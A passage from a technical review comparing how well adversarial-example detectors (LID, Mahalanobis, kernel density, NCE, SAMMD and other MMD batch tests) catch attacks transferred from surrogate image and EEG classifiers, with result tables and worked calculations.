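The other rows fit this pattern less well. For the DeepCNN on motor imagery, LID detected attacks from a ShallowCNN better than those from another DeepCNN. Mahalanobis benefited from a shared architecture only in the first row. In the other 17 transfer tests, its AUC stayed between 50.6% and 56.7% regardless of the surrogate. For some targets, its AUC also had little room to fall, since it reached only 63.73% on same-model attacks against the motor imagery DeepCNN.

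### How much of the fall comes from failed attacks?

Chen and Wu counted only successful same-model attacks. For transferred attacks, they used every recording that the target model had labelled correctly before the attack, whether or not the attack worked. They pointed out that the weaker attacks might explain part of the drop in detection.

Their accuracy figures allow a rough check. If an attack lowers the target's accuracy from 45% to 26%, about 43% of the attacks on correctly labelled recordings succeeded. If successful transferred attacks are as easy to detect as same-model ones, and failed attacks look exactly like clean recordings, the overall AUC would be a weighted average of the same-model AUC and 50%. The next table compares this prediction with the measured AUC for 12 of the 18 combinations.

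| Task and target | Surrogate | Successful attacks | LID: predicted → measured | Mahalanobis: predicted → measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor imagery, EEGNet | DeepCNN | 43% | 67.9 → 68.8 | 67.9 → 53.5 |
| Motor imagery, EEGNet | ShallowCNN | 62% | 76.1 → 70.7 | 76.1 → 53.6 |
| Motor imagery, DeepCNN | DeepCNN | 58% | 66.0 → 65.6 | 58.0 → 55.2 |
| Motor imagery, DeepCNN | ShallowCNN | 73% | 69.8 → 69.5 | 60.0 → 56.7 |
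| Motor imagery, ShallowCNN | DeepCNN | 45% | 64.3 → 67.3 | 59.3 → 56.2 |
| Motor imagery, ShallowCNN | ShallowCNN | 83% | 76.4 → 73.6 | 67.3 → 54.5 |
| Feedback, EEGNet | EEGNet | 79% | 86.9 → 75.5 | 84.7 → 52.2 |
| Feedback, EEGNet | ShallowCNN | 12% | 55.4 → 61.9 | 55.1 → 52.4 |
| Feedback, DeepCNN | EEGNet | 59% | 73.1 → 76.1 | 62.4 → 50.8 |
| Feedback, DeepCNN | ShallowCNN | 10% | 53.9 → 57.1 | 52.1 → 52.2 |
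| Feedback, ShallowCNN | EEGNet | 20% | 58.4 → 62.8 | 53.4 → 55.5 |
| Feedback, ShallowCNN | ShallowCNN | 49% | 71.0 → 71.0 | 58.4 → 52.8 |

For LID, the prediction is within 5 points of the measured AUC in nine of the 12 cases. Failed attacks could therefore account for most of LID's apparent loss. They would also explain the exception in the first table, because attacks from a ShallowCNN fooled the motor imagery DeepCNN more often than attacks from another DeepCNN did. The clearest sign of a real loss comes from the feedback EEGNet, where LID scored 11 points below the prediction on attacks from another EEGNet.

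The close match doesn't prove that LID catches successful attacks as well as before. Measured AUCs above the prediction suggest that failed attacks may score somewhat higher than clean recordings. If so, successful attacks must score lower than the calculation assumes.

The Mahalanobis detector's AUC fell sharply even between two networks with the same architecture, and failed attacks do not fully explain the drop. On the feedback EEGNet, about 79% of the attacks from another EEGNet succeeded, yet the overall AUC was 52.19%. Even if the detector had scored every failed attack as cleaner than every clean recording, its AUC on the successful ones could not have exceeded about 66%, compared with 93.62% for same-model attacks.

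Chen and Wu suggest that Mahalanobis did worse because it compares each input with averages from the training data, which came from other people. LID takes its neighbours from the test data instead. EEG recordings differ a lot between people, so Mahalanobis may be unusually weak on them, and the result may not carry over to photographs.

### Training on attacks from a surrogate

A defender who expects transferred attacks could train the detector on attacks from a surrogate. Chen and Wu tested this by generating the training attacks with their second surrogate and the test attacks with their first. LID's average AUC over the 18 combinations rose from 69.2% to 69.9%, while Mahalanobis's fell from 55.0% to 54.1%. Even for the motor imagery EEGNet, the largest gain was from 77.29% to 80.72%, for Mahalanobis on attacks from another EEGNet.

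This is expected of a detector with a single score, since refitting can at most reverse its ranking of the inputs. The other settings, such as LID's number of neighbours, made little difference, so the weak results must come mainly from the scores themselves, which hardly separate transferred attacks from clean recordings. A detector with many layers might gain more from such training, because it could change the weights.

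Dropout uncertainty did benefit from surrogate training, mainly where same-model training had reversed its ranking, a reversal also seen in Ma and colleagues' tests. On the feedback ShallowCNN, its AUC was 99.72% for same-model attacks. For attacks from another ShallowCNN, the AUC was 41.72% after same-model training and 56.54% after surrogate training, close to the 58.28% that reversing the first ranking would give. In Chen and Wu's figures, lower scores after same-model training mostly affect this detector, although their paper describes them as a problem for many detectors.

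They also tested the FGSM-trained detectors on Carlini–Wagner attacks made directly on the target network. Averaged over the six targets, LID scored 78% and Mahalanobis 82%. Compared with same-model FGSM attacks, LID lost about 10 points and Mahalanobis gained 6. Both did considerably worse on transferred FGSM attacks, but those results again include failed transfers, so they don't establish that changing the network hurts LID more than changing the attack method.

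### A different attack from a different network

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2019) ran a similar test on images in *Learning to Characterize Adversarial Subspaces*, but changed the attack method in every case. They first tested same-model attacks using 10,000 test images from each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The CIFAR targets were a ResNet, a DenseNet and ShuffleNet, a small convolutional network for devices with little computing power. The detectors used features from several layers, and their harmless training images included noisy ones.

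They tested their own detector, the Neighbor Context Encoder (NCE), alongside LID and Mahalanobis. Unlike LID, NCE learns how to score an image instead of using a fixed formula, and it takes the neighbours' classes into account. In each layer, it finds the 50 clean images nearest to the input and records each one's distance, class and rank. A small Transformer, a network that can relate all the neighbours to one another, turns this list into a probability of attack.

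The table gives the AUCs (%) for LID, Mahalanobis and NCE, in that order, when the training and test attacks were of the same kind and were generated on the target model.

| Target | Carlini–Wagner | DeepFool | BIM | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ShuffleNet | 72.64 / 62.16 / 82.89 | 79.24 / 67.26 / 84.94 | 98.02 / 98.68 / 98.74 | 93.65 / 99.36 / 99.73 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 88.76 / 97.36 / 97.57 | 91.01 / 94.73 / 94.97 | 95.79 / 99.55 / 99.62 | 99.41 / 99.93 / 99.95 |
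| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 85.55 / 88.07 / 94.41 | 99.64 / 99.82 / 99.89 | 99.64 / 99.90 / 99.87 | 99.86 / 99.94 / 99.97 |
| CIFAR-100, ShuffleNet | 61.71 / 69.77 / 80.39 | 66.37 / 73.35 / 84.35 | 92.37 / 96.92 / 97.62 | 92.57 / 99.30 / 99.83 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 75.62 / 94.11 / 96.65 | 68.81 / 88.05 / 88.69 | 96.11 / 97.07 / 98.68 | 98.77 / 99.77 / 99.93 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 71.29 / 80.99 / 90.84 | 70.34 / 74.25 / 82.88 | 99.25 / 99.78 / 99.82 | 97.99 / 99.71 / 99.91 |
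| ImageNet, ResNet | 72.30 / 64.97 / 63.79 | 96.45 / 96.56 / 97.86 | 93.33 / 97.82 / 99.56 | 92.96 / 98.21 / 99.55 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 63.74 / 61.52 / 63.90 | 97.60 / 97.65 / 98.03 | 93.77 / 96.60 / 98.54 | 96.07 / 98.63 / 98.82 |

Detection depends heavily on the target's own architecture, even when the attack isn't transferred. Against Carlini–Wagner attacks on CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis detector scored 97.36% on the ResNet and 62.16% on ShuffleNet. This supports the earlier guess that differences in architecture partly explain why studies of the same detector disagree.

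Mao and colleagues tested transfer between a ResNet and a ShuffleNet on CIFAR-10, training detectors on FGSM or BIM attacks and testing them on DeepFool or Carlini–Wagner attacks. In one test, LID was trained on FGSM attacks from ShuffleNet and reached an AUC of 67.36% on DeepFool attacks from the ResNet. That is 26 points below its 93.65% on ShuffleNet's own FGSM attacks, but both the attack method and the network had changed. LID reached only 79.24% on ShuffleNet's DeepFool attacks even when trained on them, so 14 of the 26 points reflect the difficulty of DeepFool. The other 12 combine the effects of training on FGSM and changing the network.

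The next table isolates the effect of the network by comparing two tests that differ only in which network the test attacks came from. In both tests, the detectors were trained on BIM attacks against the ResNet. The first column of AUCs shows how detectors would have performed if trained on the same attack they are tested on.

| Test attack and detector | Trained on the test attack, both from the ResNet | Trained on BIM, test attacks from the ResNet | Trained on BIM, test attacks from ShuffleNet |
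|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool, LID | 91.01 | 83.98 | 57.76 |
| DeepFool, Mahalanobis | 94.73 | 88.72 | 63.26 |
| DeepFool, NCE | 94.97 | 88.81 | 80.58 |
| Carlini–Wagner, LID | 88.76 | 78.86 | 52.77 |
| Carlini–Wagner, Mahalanobis | 97.36 | 93.72 | 67.15 |
| Carlini–Wagner, NCE | 97.57 | 94.60 | 84.31 |

Training LID and Mahalanobis on the wrong attack lowered their detection scores by 4 to 10 points, and switching to attacks from another network lowered them by a further 25 to 27. The change of network lowered NCE's score by 8 to 10 points.

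Mao and colleagues do not state which network's features the detector uses, so the table is based on the assumption that it protects the network that supplied its training attacks. If it instead protected the network that supplied the test attacks, the test would measure the effect of training on a surrogate's attacks. In that case, for DeepFool attacks on the ResNet, switching the BIM training attacks from the ResNet to ShuffleNet would lower LID from 83.98% to 50.01% and Mahalanobis from 88.72% to 54.75%.

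Under the second reading, though, a Mahalanobis detector protecting ShuffleNet would, oddly, score higher on Carlini–Wagner attacks when trained on the ResNet's BIM attacks (67.15%) than when trained on ShuffleNet's own (55.71%). The detector trained on the ResNet's attacks would even beat one trained on Carlini–Wagner attacks, which scores 62.16%. The first reading avoids this and fits the paper's description of replaying a surrogate's attacks to the target.

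On that reading, the results with ShuffleNet as the target look quite different. These are the AUCs for Mahalanobis.

| Training attack on ShuffleNet | Test attack | Test attacks from ShuffleNet | Test attacks from the ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | DeepFool | 64.39 | 68.10 |
| FGSM | Carlini–Wagner | 50.64 | 64.34 |
| BIM | DeepFool | 55.84 | 54.75 |
| BIM | Carlini–Wagner | 55.71 | 50.05 |

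After FGSM training, the detector did 4 and 14 points better on attacks from the other network, while after BIM training it did slightly worse. Detection therefore falls sharply when attacks transfer in one direction between these two architectures, but not consistently in the other. One reason is that the Mahalanobis detector on ShuffleNet already did poorly on these attacks when they came from its own network, with AUCs between 50.64% and 64.39%, so its AUC had little room to fall.

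Mao and colleagues do not report how many transferred attacks fooled the target. DeepFool and low-confidence Carlini–Wagner attacks often fail on another network, so a large share of the test images may not have fooled it. Failed attacks can't explain the whole drop in detection, however. On DeepFool attacks from ShuffleNet, LID scored 57.76% after BIM training on the ResNet but 71.47% after FGSM training. The images and the target were the same in both cases, so this 14-point difference comes from the detector's training. The FGSM-trained detector scored only 1 point lower on ShuffleNet's DeepFool attacks than on the ResNet's.

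NCE's results support the same conclusion. If NCE could not distinguish failed attacks from clean images, at least 61% of the attacks would have had to succeed for it to reach its AUC of 80.58%, even with perfect detection of the successful ones. So either most of the attacks succeeded or the failed ones changed the ResNet's features detectably. In both cases, the features contained information about the attacks that the BIM-trained LID and Mahalanobis detectors did not use.

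A learned detector does not fully solve transferred attacks. With ShuffleNet as the target and BIM as the training attack, NCE scored only 65.13% on DeepFool attacks from the ResNet and 58.84% on Carlini–Wagner attacks.

Mao and colleagues also tried to evade all three detectors by moving each attacked image's features towards those of a clean image from another class. This worked for 72% of the attacks on LID, 80% on Mahalanobis and 16% on NCE. NCE may be less robust than the 16% suggests. The search for neighbours prevents an attacker from computing an exact gradient, so the attack used an approximation, and a better one might succeed more often.

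### Where detection held up

By contrast, Goibert, Ricatte and Dohmatob (2022), in *An Adversarial Robustness Perspective on the Topology of Neural Networks*, found that LID and Mahalanobis had similar AUCs on transferred attacks and on attacks made directly on the target. They used LeNets, which are small convolutional networks, on MNIST and on Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing images in the same format. For each dataset, they attacked a separate control network with the same LeNet architecture and passed the attacks that fooled it to the target.

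The detectors in this test were trained without attacks, so they couldn't learn layer weights that suit only attacks made on the same model. Goibert and colleagues fitted a one-class support vector machine to the LID or Mahalanobis scores of clean images. This program learns a boundary around a single group of examples and flags anything outside it as suspicious. The researchers also turned off the input change that Lee and colleagues had added to the Mahalanobis score.

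A detector trained only on clean data is less accurate on attacks that a defender could have anticipated. On a ResNet trained on SVHN, with PGD attacks made directly on the target, LID had an AUC of 77.6% without attacks in its training data and 83.5% with them. Mahalanobis had 71.2% without them and 77.2% with them. A detector trained only on clean data may therefore look more stable under transfer partly because it starts from a lower score.

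Their result still shows that transfer does not always ruin detection, but the conditions were favourable. The networks shared an architecture, the images were simple, and the detectors had no training attacks to overfit. Chen and Wu's results suggest that a shared architecture is not enough to preserve detection. On attacks from another EEGNet, their LID detector lost 5 points in the motor imagery task and 21 in the feedback task, and their Mahalanobis detector lost 15 and 41.

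Goibert and colleagues only required each attack to fool the control network, so their test may also include attacks that failed to fool the target. If it included many, the similar AUCs would mean that the detectors also flagged inputs that the target labelled correctly. That is plausible on MNIST, where LID flagged more than half of the failed attacks at the highest attack confidence in Lu and colleagues' test.

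Their own detector, which did better than both in the transfer test, uses the connections between units instead of distances between images. For each input, it calculates a connection's strength by multiplying the size of its weight by the activity of the unit that feeds it. It keeps only connections whose weights grew little during training, on the theory that attacks use them and clean images rarely do. It then adds these connections from strongest to weakest and records when separate groups of units join up. These records should differ between clean images and attacks.

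### Kernel density

Very little direct evidence exists on kernel density. Chen and Wu borrowed dropout uncertainty from Feinman and colleagues' detector but left out the density score. Mao and colleagues cite kernel density as an earlier method but use only LID and Mahalanobis as baselines, and Goibert and colleagues use the same two.

*Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Pang, Du and colleagues, 2017) tested detection on attacks transferred from a 32-layer ResNet surrogate to a 56-layer ResNet target, both trained on CIFAR-10. The paper mainly proposed reverse cross-entropy, a new way of training the classifier. The network learns to give the true class the lowest output and all the other classes equal outputs, and the signs of the logits are then flipped. This should gather clean images into narrower regions of feature space and make attacks easier to detect.

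The AUCs for kernel density on transferred attacks were as follows.

| Training of the target | Surrogate with ordinary training | Surrogate with reverse cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.0 | 90.8 |
| Reverse cross-entropy | 89.1 | 84.9 |

The transferred attack behind the 75.0% for two ordinarily trained networks included Carlini and Wagner's penalty for low density, so it was designed to evade the surrogate's detector as well as fool the surrogate. Kernel density's 95.3% on same-model Carlini–Wagner attacks against the 32-layer ResNet came from an attack without that penalty, so the gap between the two figures may not be due to the change of architecture alone.

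The proper baseline is the same evasive attack made directly on a network, which kernel density failed to detect. On the 32-layer ResNet with ordinary training, nearly all the evasive attacks had a higher density than the median training image. If clean test images have similar densities to training images, a random clean image would have a higher density than such an attack at most about half the time, giving an AUC of about 50% or less. The 75.0% is an improvement on that, because making the attack look normal in the surrogate's features only partly made it look normal in the target's.

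Fewer than 15% of the evasive attacks caused the CIFAR-10 target network to misclassify, although the two networks had very similar designs. On MNIST, fewer than half succeeded, and the AUC was above 95% in all four combinations. Pang and colleagues included only successful attacks in their same-model AUCs but don't say whether they did the same for transferred attacks. Their experiment shows that kernel density can catch some transferred attacks that would have evaded it on the original network, but it doesn't measure how well kernel density detects ordinary attacks after transfer.

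The ImageNet experiments in *LiBRe* (2021) transferred attacks made on a 152-layer ResNet to detectors based on a 50-layer ResNet, but they leave this gap open because they include kernel density and LID only in same-model tests. The stated reason is that both need a separate detector for each attack. That reason applies less to kernel density, which can work with a threshold set on clean images alone.

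Dropout uncertainty was tested on both same-model and transferred attacks. Its AUC for PGD was 100% on same-model attacks and 66.0% on transferred ones. For two other iterative attacks, it fell from 100% to 72.3% and from 99.9% to 69.5%. The new detector in *LiBRe*, which varies the weights of the network's last block and measures how much the features change, had an AUC of at least 98.2% on every transferred attack. As in Mao and colleagues' work, another detector could still identify attacks that an older score detected poorly.

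### Tests from 2026

Recent studies still leave the comparison incomplete. Zhang and colleagues made attacks mainly on ResNets and DenseNets and computed LID and Mahalanobis scores from ResNet features. Some of the attacks therefore probably came from a different architecture, but Zhang and colleagues do not report results for these separately from same-architecture attacks. They also do not include kernel density as a baseline.

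*AEGIS* (2026) reports results separately for each source architecture, but its detector is of a different kind, combining a filter for the image's content with a classifier that estimates its own uncertainty. The system uses a ResNet-18, and the attacks came from a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121. The AUC for FGSM was 91.2% from the ResNet and 90.3% from the DenseNet, and for PGD it was 89.1% and 88.2%. Switching the source from the ResNet to the DenseNet therefore lowered the AUC by only 0.9 points for each attack, far less than the differences between architectures in Chen and Wu's first row. *USAD* (2026) includes attacks from a more distant architecture, a Swin Transformer, and uses ResNet-18 features to detect them, but it tests batches of inputs instead of single ones.

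## Do tests on batches of inputs lose power in the same way?

Some batch tests lose much of their power on transferred attacks, but others that use the same features lose almost none. In June 2026, *USAD* reported tests of SAMMD, which compares the target model's features for incoming images with its features for clean ones. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 as the target, SAMMD flagged 99.5% of batches of 50 AutoAttack images made on that network, but only 37% to 40% of batches made on three other networks. Two new statistics flagged at least 99.3% of the transferred batches.

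### How a two-sample test works

A two-sample test compares a batch of incoming images with a set of clean reference images to check whether both could have come from the same distribution. It gives one result for the whole batch. The test's power is its detection rate, counted over batches. The studies in this section all aim to flag no more than 5% of clean batches.

The usual statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

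MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 · average k(x, y),

where x and x′ are different reference images, y and y′ are different images from the batch, and k measures how similar two images are. A common choice for k is the Gaussian kernel, which kernel density detectors also use. If both sets come from the same distribution, images from different sets are about as similar as images from the same set, and the result is close to zero.

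Suppose each image has a single feature, the reference images are at 0 and 1, the batch images are at 2 and 3, and the bandwidth is 1. The similarity within each set is 0.368, and the average similarity between the sets is 0.101. MMD² is then 0.368 + 0.368 − 2 × 0.101, or about 0.53.

A permutation test determines whether such a value is large enough to raise an alarm. It pools the two sets, splits the pool at random into sets of the original sizes, and computes the MMD again. *USAD* repeats this 100 times and flags the batch if the original value is among the top 5%. If the batch is clean, the original split is no different from a random one, so its MMD lands in the top 5% at most 5% of the time.

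In the example, there are three ways to split the four values into pairs, and they give 0.53, −0.02 and −0.52. The original split gives the highest value, but this would also happen one time in three with a clean batch, so four images are too few to justify an alarm at a 5% false-alarm rate.

A batch test can detect differences too small to detect in a single image. Suppose a detector's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for clean images and on 0.5 for attacks. At a 5% false-alarm rate, testing one image at a time catches 13% of attacks, while testing the average score of 50 images catches 97% of attacked batches, because averaging cancels out most of the random variation.

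This advantage depends on the attacks arriving together. *USAD* reports that halving the share of attacks in a batch roughly quadruples the number of images the test needs. Enlarging the batch alone eventually stops helping, because the size of the reference set also limits the test. In one comparison with 100 reference images and batches of 1,000 that contained ten attacks, none of the five tests flagged more than 7% of the batches. An alarm also doesn't identify which images are attacks, and harmless changes in the data can cause false alarms. The paper's two new statistics flagged 8% and 10% of clean batches from CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of images of the same ten kinds of object as CIFAR-10.

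### SAMMD

Carlini and Wagner found in 2017 that an MMD test usually failed to distinguish attacks from clean CIFAR-10 images. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, blamed the way earlier researchers had used MMD. The older test applied a Gaussian kernel to the pixels and did not tune the bandwidth. Their replacement, semantic-aware MMD (SAMMD), measures similarity as

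k(x, y) = [(1 − λ) · s(x, y) + λ] · q(x, y),

where s is a Gaussian kernel on the target's features at the last hidden layer, q is a Gaussian kernel on the images themselves, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. Two images count as similar only if their pixels are similar, and they count for more if the target also represents them similarly. Gao and colleagues chose the last hidden layer because attacks made directly on a ResNet-18 differed most from clean images there.

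SAMMD uses part of the suspicious data to choose λ and the two bandwidths to maximise its estimated power, then runs the test on the rest. Unlike LID or Mahalanobis detectors that combine layers, it doesn't need training attacks made in advance, but it does need enough suspicious images for both steps.

SAMMD also replaces the permutation test with a wild bootstrap, which multiplies the terms of the statistic by random weights. The permutation test assumes that the images are independent, which may be false if an attacker makes several adversarial images from one original.

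Gao and colleagues also tried to build batch tests from the older detectors by applying MMD to LID and Mahalanobis scores. Both tests flagged far more than 5% of clean batches, so they did not measure the tests' power. They attributed the false alarms to the scores' sensitivity to any disturbance, although these batches contained only unaltered images.

The paper that introduced SAMMD reported that the test still worked well when PGD was run against either a ResNet-18 or a ResNet-34 and the features came from the other network. However, the two networks have closely related designs, and the attack could change each pixel by about 8/255, twice the budget in the 2026 transfer test.

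### SAMMD on attacks from other architectures

*USAD* repeated the test with less similar networks. Its surrogates were two WideResNets, which have more features per layer than an ordinary ResNet, and a Swin Transformer. The table shows SAMMD's power on CIFAR-10 for a budget of 4/255 and batches of 50.

| Network attacked | AutoAttack | BIM | Carlini–Wagner | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
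| ResNet-18 (same-model) | 0.995 | 0.689 | 0.434 | 0.610 | 0.562 |
| WideResNet-28 | 0.387 | 0.193 | 0.227 | 0.769 | 0.319 |
| WideResNet-70 | 0.398 | 0.207 | 0.227 | 0.792 | 0.199 |
| Swin | 0.365 | 0.306 | 0.279 | 0.600 | 0.403 |

The paper's version of this table labels the attacked networks "Target Model", which is easy to misread. ResNet-18 supplies the features in every row, so it is the target in the usual sense, and the other three networks are surrogates.

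Power falls for four of the five attacks. For FGSM, it rises by 16 and 18 points with the two WideResNets and barely changes with Swin. Smaller differences in the table may not be reliable. SAMMD's power on same-model PGD attacks is 0.562 here but 0.832 in another table in the same paper, with the same network, budget and batch size. That 27-point discrepancy is larger than the apparent effect of transfer for PGD attacks from WideResNet-28 or Swin. The drop of about 60 points for AutoAttack is much too large for a discrepancy of that size to explain.

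Part of the loss may also have causes other than the change of network. SAMMD often missed attacks on WideResNet-28 even when that network supplied the features, with a power of 0.748 for AutoAttack, 0.287 for BIM and 0.367 for PGD. With ResNet-18 features, its power was 36 percentage points lower for AutoAttack, but only 9 points lower for BIM and 5 for PGD.

Tests that combine several kernels lost less power. For AutoAttack, one of them, MMD-DUAL, had a power of 1.000 on same-model attacks and 0.937, 0.988 and 1.000 on attacks from the three surrogates. Its lowest power on any transferred attack was 0.764, for BIM from WideResNet-28. Using MMD therefore doesn't necessarily lead to losses as large as SAMMD's.

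### Which network did the attacks have to fool?

If many of the transferred attacks failed to fool ResNet-18, SAMMD may have lost power because many images in each batch looked clean. *USAD* is unclear about whether the attacks had to fool ResNet-18. It says it detects attacks that "successfully fool the threat model", and elsewhere uses "threat model" for the network that supplies the features. Read literally, this means every transferred attack had to fool ResNet-18.

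But the paper also describes attacking all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, mentions no step for removing failed attacks, and gives no success rates for transferred attacks. The requirement may mean only that the attacks had to fool the network they were made on.

### Two statistics that kept their power

*USAD* argues that MMD mainly responds to a shift in where a set of images is centred, whereas attacks may instead change how widely the features spread or how stable they are. It introduces one statistic for spread and one for stability. Both use ResNet-18's last hidden layer, as SAMMD does.

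Variance discrepancy compares the spread of the clean images with that of the batch. With a Gaussian kernel, the spread V of a set is 1 minus the average similarity between different images in it. The statistic is (V_clean − V_batch)². If the average similarity is 0.40 among clean images and 0.55 in the batch, the spreads are 0.60 and 0.45, and the statistic is 0.0225. Because the difference is squared, the statistic increases by the same amount whether the batch is tighter or more scattered than the clean images by a given difference in V.

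Perturbation-based covariance discrepancy measures how the features change under noise. For each image, the test runs 200 copies with slightly different random noise through the network and computes the covariance matrix of their features. It then applies the MMD formula to these matrices instead of the features themselves. Attacks often lie near a decision boundary, so, according to the paper, their features should be less stable than those of clean images.

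The full detector combines the two statistics, giving less weight to information they share. Its formula has the same form as a squared Mahalanobis distance, with the two statistics in place of the features.

Both the covariance statistic and the combined test had a power of 1.000 for all five attacks from all four networks. The variance statistic's lowest power on transferred attacks was 0.993, for BIM from WideResNet-28. These values are so close to the maximum that a loss of power might appear only with smaller batches or weaker attacks. The variance statistic is also less dependable than these results suggest, since it flagged only 32% of PGD batches when WideResNet-28 supplied both the attacks and the features. The combined test flagged 96% of those batches.

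The new statistics also help show whether failed attacks explain SAMMD's losses. The next table gives the share of batches flagged when the researchers replaced some of the same-model PGD attacks with clean images. Each batch again contained 50 images, and the budget was 4/255.

| Clean images in the batch | SAMMD | Variance | Perturbation covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.828 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
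| 20% | 0.620 | 1.000 | 0.952 |
| 40% | 0.344 | 1.000 | 0.356 |
| 60% | 0.196 | 0.998 | 0.142 |
| 80% | 0.052 | 0.778 | 0.066 |
| 100% | 0.040 | 0.060 | 0.056 |

SAMMD's power on transferred PGD attacks was between 0.199 and 0.403. In this table, it has similar power when roughly 36% to 60% of the images are clean. If that share of the transferred attacks had failed and looked like clean images, the failures alone could explain SAMMD's results. The variance statistic would still have flagged nearly every batch, so its high power doesn't rule out this explanation.

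The covariance statistic's results are evidence against this explanation. Its power drops to 0.356 when 40% of the images are clean, but stayed at 1.000 for every transferred attack. So either most of the transferred attacks succeeded, or the failed ones still changed how ResNet-18's features respond to noise. In both cases, the features contained evidence of the attacks that SAMMD did not detect.

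### Testing every layer

Kaya, Zafar and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors*, ran a separate MMD test at each layer of the target. They set the bandwidth from the median distance between images, so the test needs no extra attacks for tuning. They also chose the clean images so that the target assigned them the same mix of labels as the batch. Otherwise, a batch of only clean horse images could cause a false alarm.

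PGD attacks were made on one CIFAR-10 network and tested on another. Each attack targeted a randomly chosen wrong label. The table shows the percentage of attacked batches flagged, first at the layer where the test worked best and then averaged over all layers.

| Surrogate → target | Attacks that succeeded | Best layer, batches of 50 | Best layer, batches of 100 | Average, batches of 50 | Average, batches of 100 |
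|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 → another ResNet-50 | 44% | 100 | 100 | 63 | 82 |
| ResNet-50 → VGG-16 | 23% | 99 | 100 | 63 | 90 |
| ResNet-50 → MobileNetV2 | 41% | 100 | 100 | 70 | 85 |
| VGG-16 → MobileNetV2 | 42% | 100 | 100 | 65 | 82 |

At the best layer, the test lost little or no power on transferred attacks. Kaya and colleagues report that batches of 50 were also enough for perfect detection of ordinary attacks made directly on the target. The transferred batches included failed attacks. In a typical batch sent to VGG-16, only about 12 of the 50 images were successful attacks, yet the test flagged 99% of these batches. If Kaya and colleagues counted an attack as successful only when it produced the intended label, some of the other 38 images may still have been misclassified.

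A defender could not count on achieving the best-layer figures, because the best layer was chosen using results on the attacks themselves. Raising an alarm whenever any layer's test is positive would avoid the choice but produce more false alarms. With 18 layers and a 5% false-alarm rate at each, up to 60% of clean batches would trigger an alarm if the layers' errors were independent. Kaya and colleagues tried two standard ways of combining the layers' results, and neither beat the best single layer.

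They also found that attacks designed to evade batch tests were easier to detect after transfer than on the network they were made for.

### Why do the two studies differ?

Both studies used batches of 50, so batch size is not an obvious explanation. It may still contribute, because SAMMD needs additional attacks to tune its kernel. Kaya and colleagues calculate that testing 50 attacks with SAMMD requires 100 in total. In their own transfer tests, doubling the batch from 50 to 100 raised the average over all layers by 15 to 27 points.

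Attack strength probably matters as well. *USAD* ran PGD for five steps with a budget of 4/255, while Kaya and colleagues ran it for 50 steps. They used a budget of about 5/255 for direct attacks on the target, but for transferred attacks they adjusted it to reach a chosen success rate and do not report the resulting values. In the 2026 paper, SAMMD's power on same-model PGD attacks rose from 0.381 at a budget of 3/255 to 0.933 at 6/255.

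The studies also used different layers. SAMMD takes its features from the last hidden layer alone, and Kaya and colleagues' results for AutoAttack show how much the choice of layer can matter. They made these attacks directly on a ResNet-50 and tested batches of 100. The table gives the percentage of batches flagged at six layers. Layer 17 is the last hidden layer, and pixel values run from 0 to 1.

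| Budget | Layer 2 | Layer 5 | Layer 8 | Layer 11 | Layer 14 | Layer 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 4 | 10 | 35 | 36 | 10 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 5 | 92 | 100 | 100 | 63 | 10 |
| 0.02 | 6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 64 |

At a budget of 0.01, the test caught every attacked batch at layers 8 and 11 but only 10% at layer 17. A test restricted to the last hidden layer can miss attacks that are easily detected at middle layers. This doesn't happen with every network and version of the attack. For example, SAMMD detected same-model AutoAttack images almost perfectly at ResNet-18's last hidden layer, with a budget of about 0.016.

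The choice of layer can't fully explain SAMMD's losses either. The variance and covariance statistics used the same last hidden layer and still flagged nearly every transferred batch, so that layer contained enough information to detect the attacks.

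## Why would a detector miss an attack made on another model?

A detector may miss a transferred attack for at least four reasons. The attack may move the target model's features less than a same-model attack does. It may move them in directions that barely affect the detector's score. The detector may have learned a decision rule that works only on the attacks it was trained on. Or the attack may contain real patterns of the wrong class, so that the target model's features look normal for the label it assigns.

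More than one of these explanations can apply to the same attack. The explanation based on the detector's learned rule has the most direct support, because researchers have changed the attacks used to train a detector and retested it on the same images. Most of the evidence for the other explanations comes from studies that measured features or transfer but didn't run a detector.

| Explanation | Expected effect on LID | Expected effect on kernel density | Evidence |
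|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller shift | usually closer to clean scores, but can rise between classes | usually closer to clean scores | shift partly measured, effect on detectors inferred |
| Different directions | small, if relative distances to neighbours hardly change | small, unless the bandwidth is narrow | inferred |
| Rule fitted to training attacks | large with many layers, almost none with one | almost none for density alone | measured, mostly for new attack methods |
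| Real patterns of the wrong class | looks like a clean image of that class | normal for that class | patterns measured, effect on detectors inferred |

### A smaller shift

An attacker who uses a surrogate follows the surrogate's gradients. The resulting pixel changes may alter the target's features less, because the two networks respond to different details of an image. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack* (Huang, Katsman and colleagues, 2019) describes adversarial examples as typically overfitted to the architecture and features of the network they came from.

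Suppose a detector's scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for clean images, 3 for same-model attacks and 1 for transferred attacks. With a threshold of 1.645, the detector flags 5% of clean images, 91% of same-model attacks and only 26% of transferred ones. Its AUC is 98% for same-model attacks and 76% for transferred ones. To catch 91% of the transferred attacks, an operator would have to lower the threshold to −0.355, and the detector would then flag 64% of clean images.

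A batch test would lose much less power. At the same false-alarm rate, a test of the average score over ten images would flag 94% of batches of transferred attacks. This may partly explain why some batch tests keep their power.

If a smaller shift were the only cause, the AUC would approach 50% but not fall below it, and stronger attacks on the surrogate would bring it back up.

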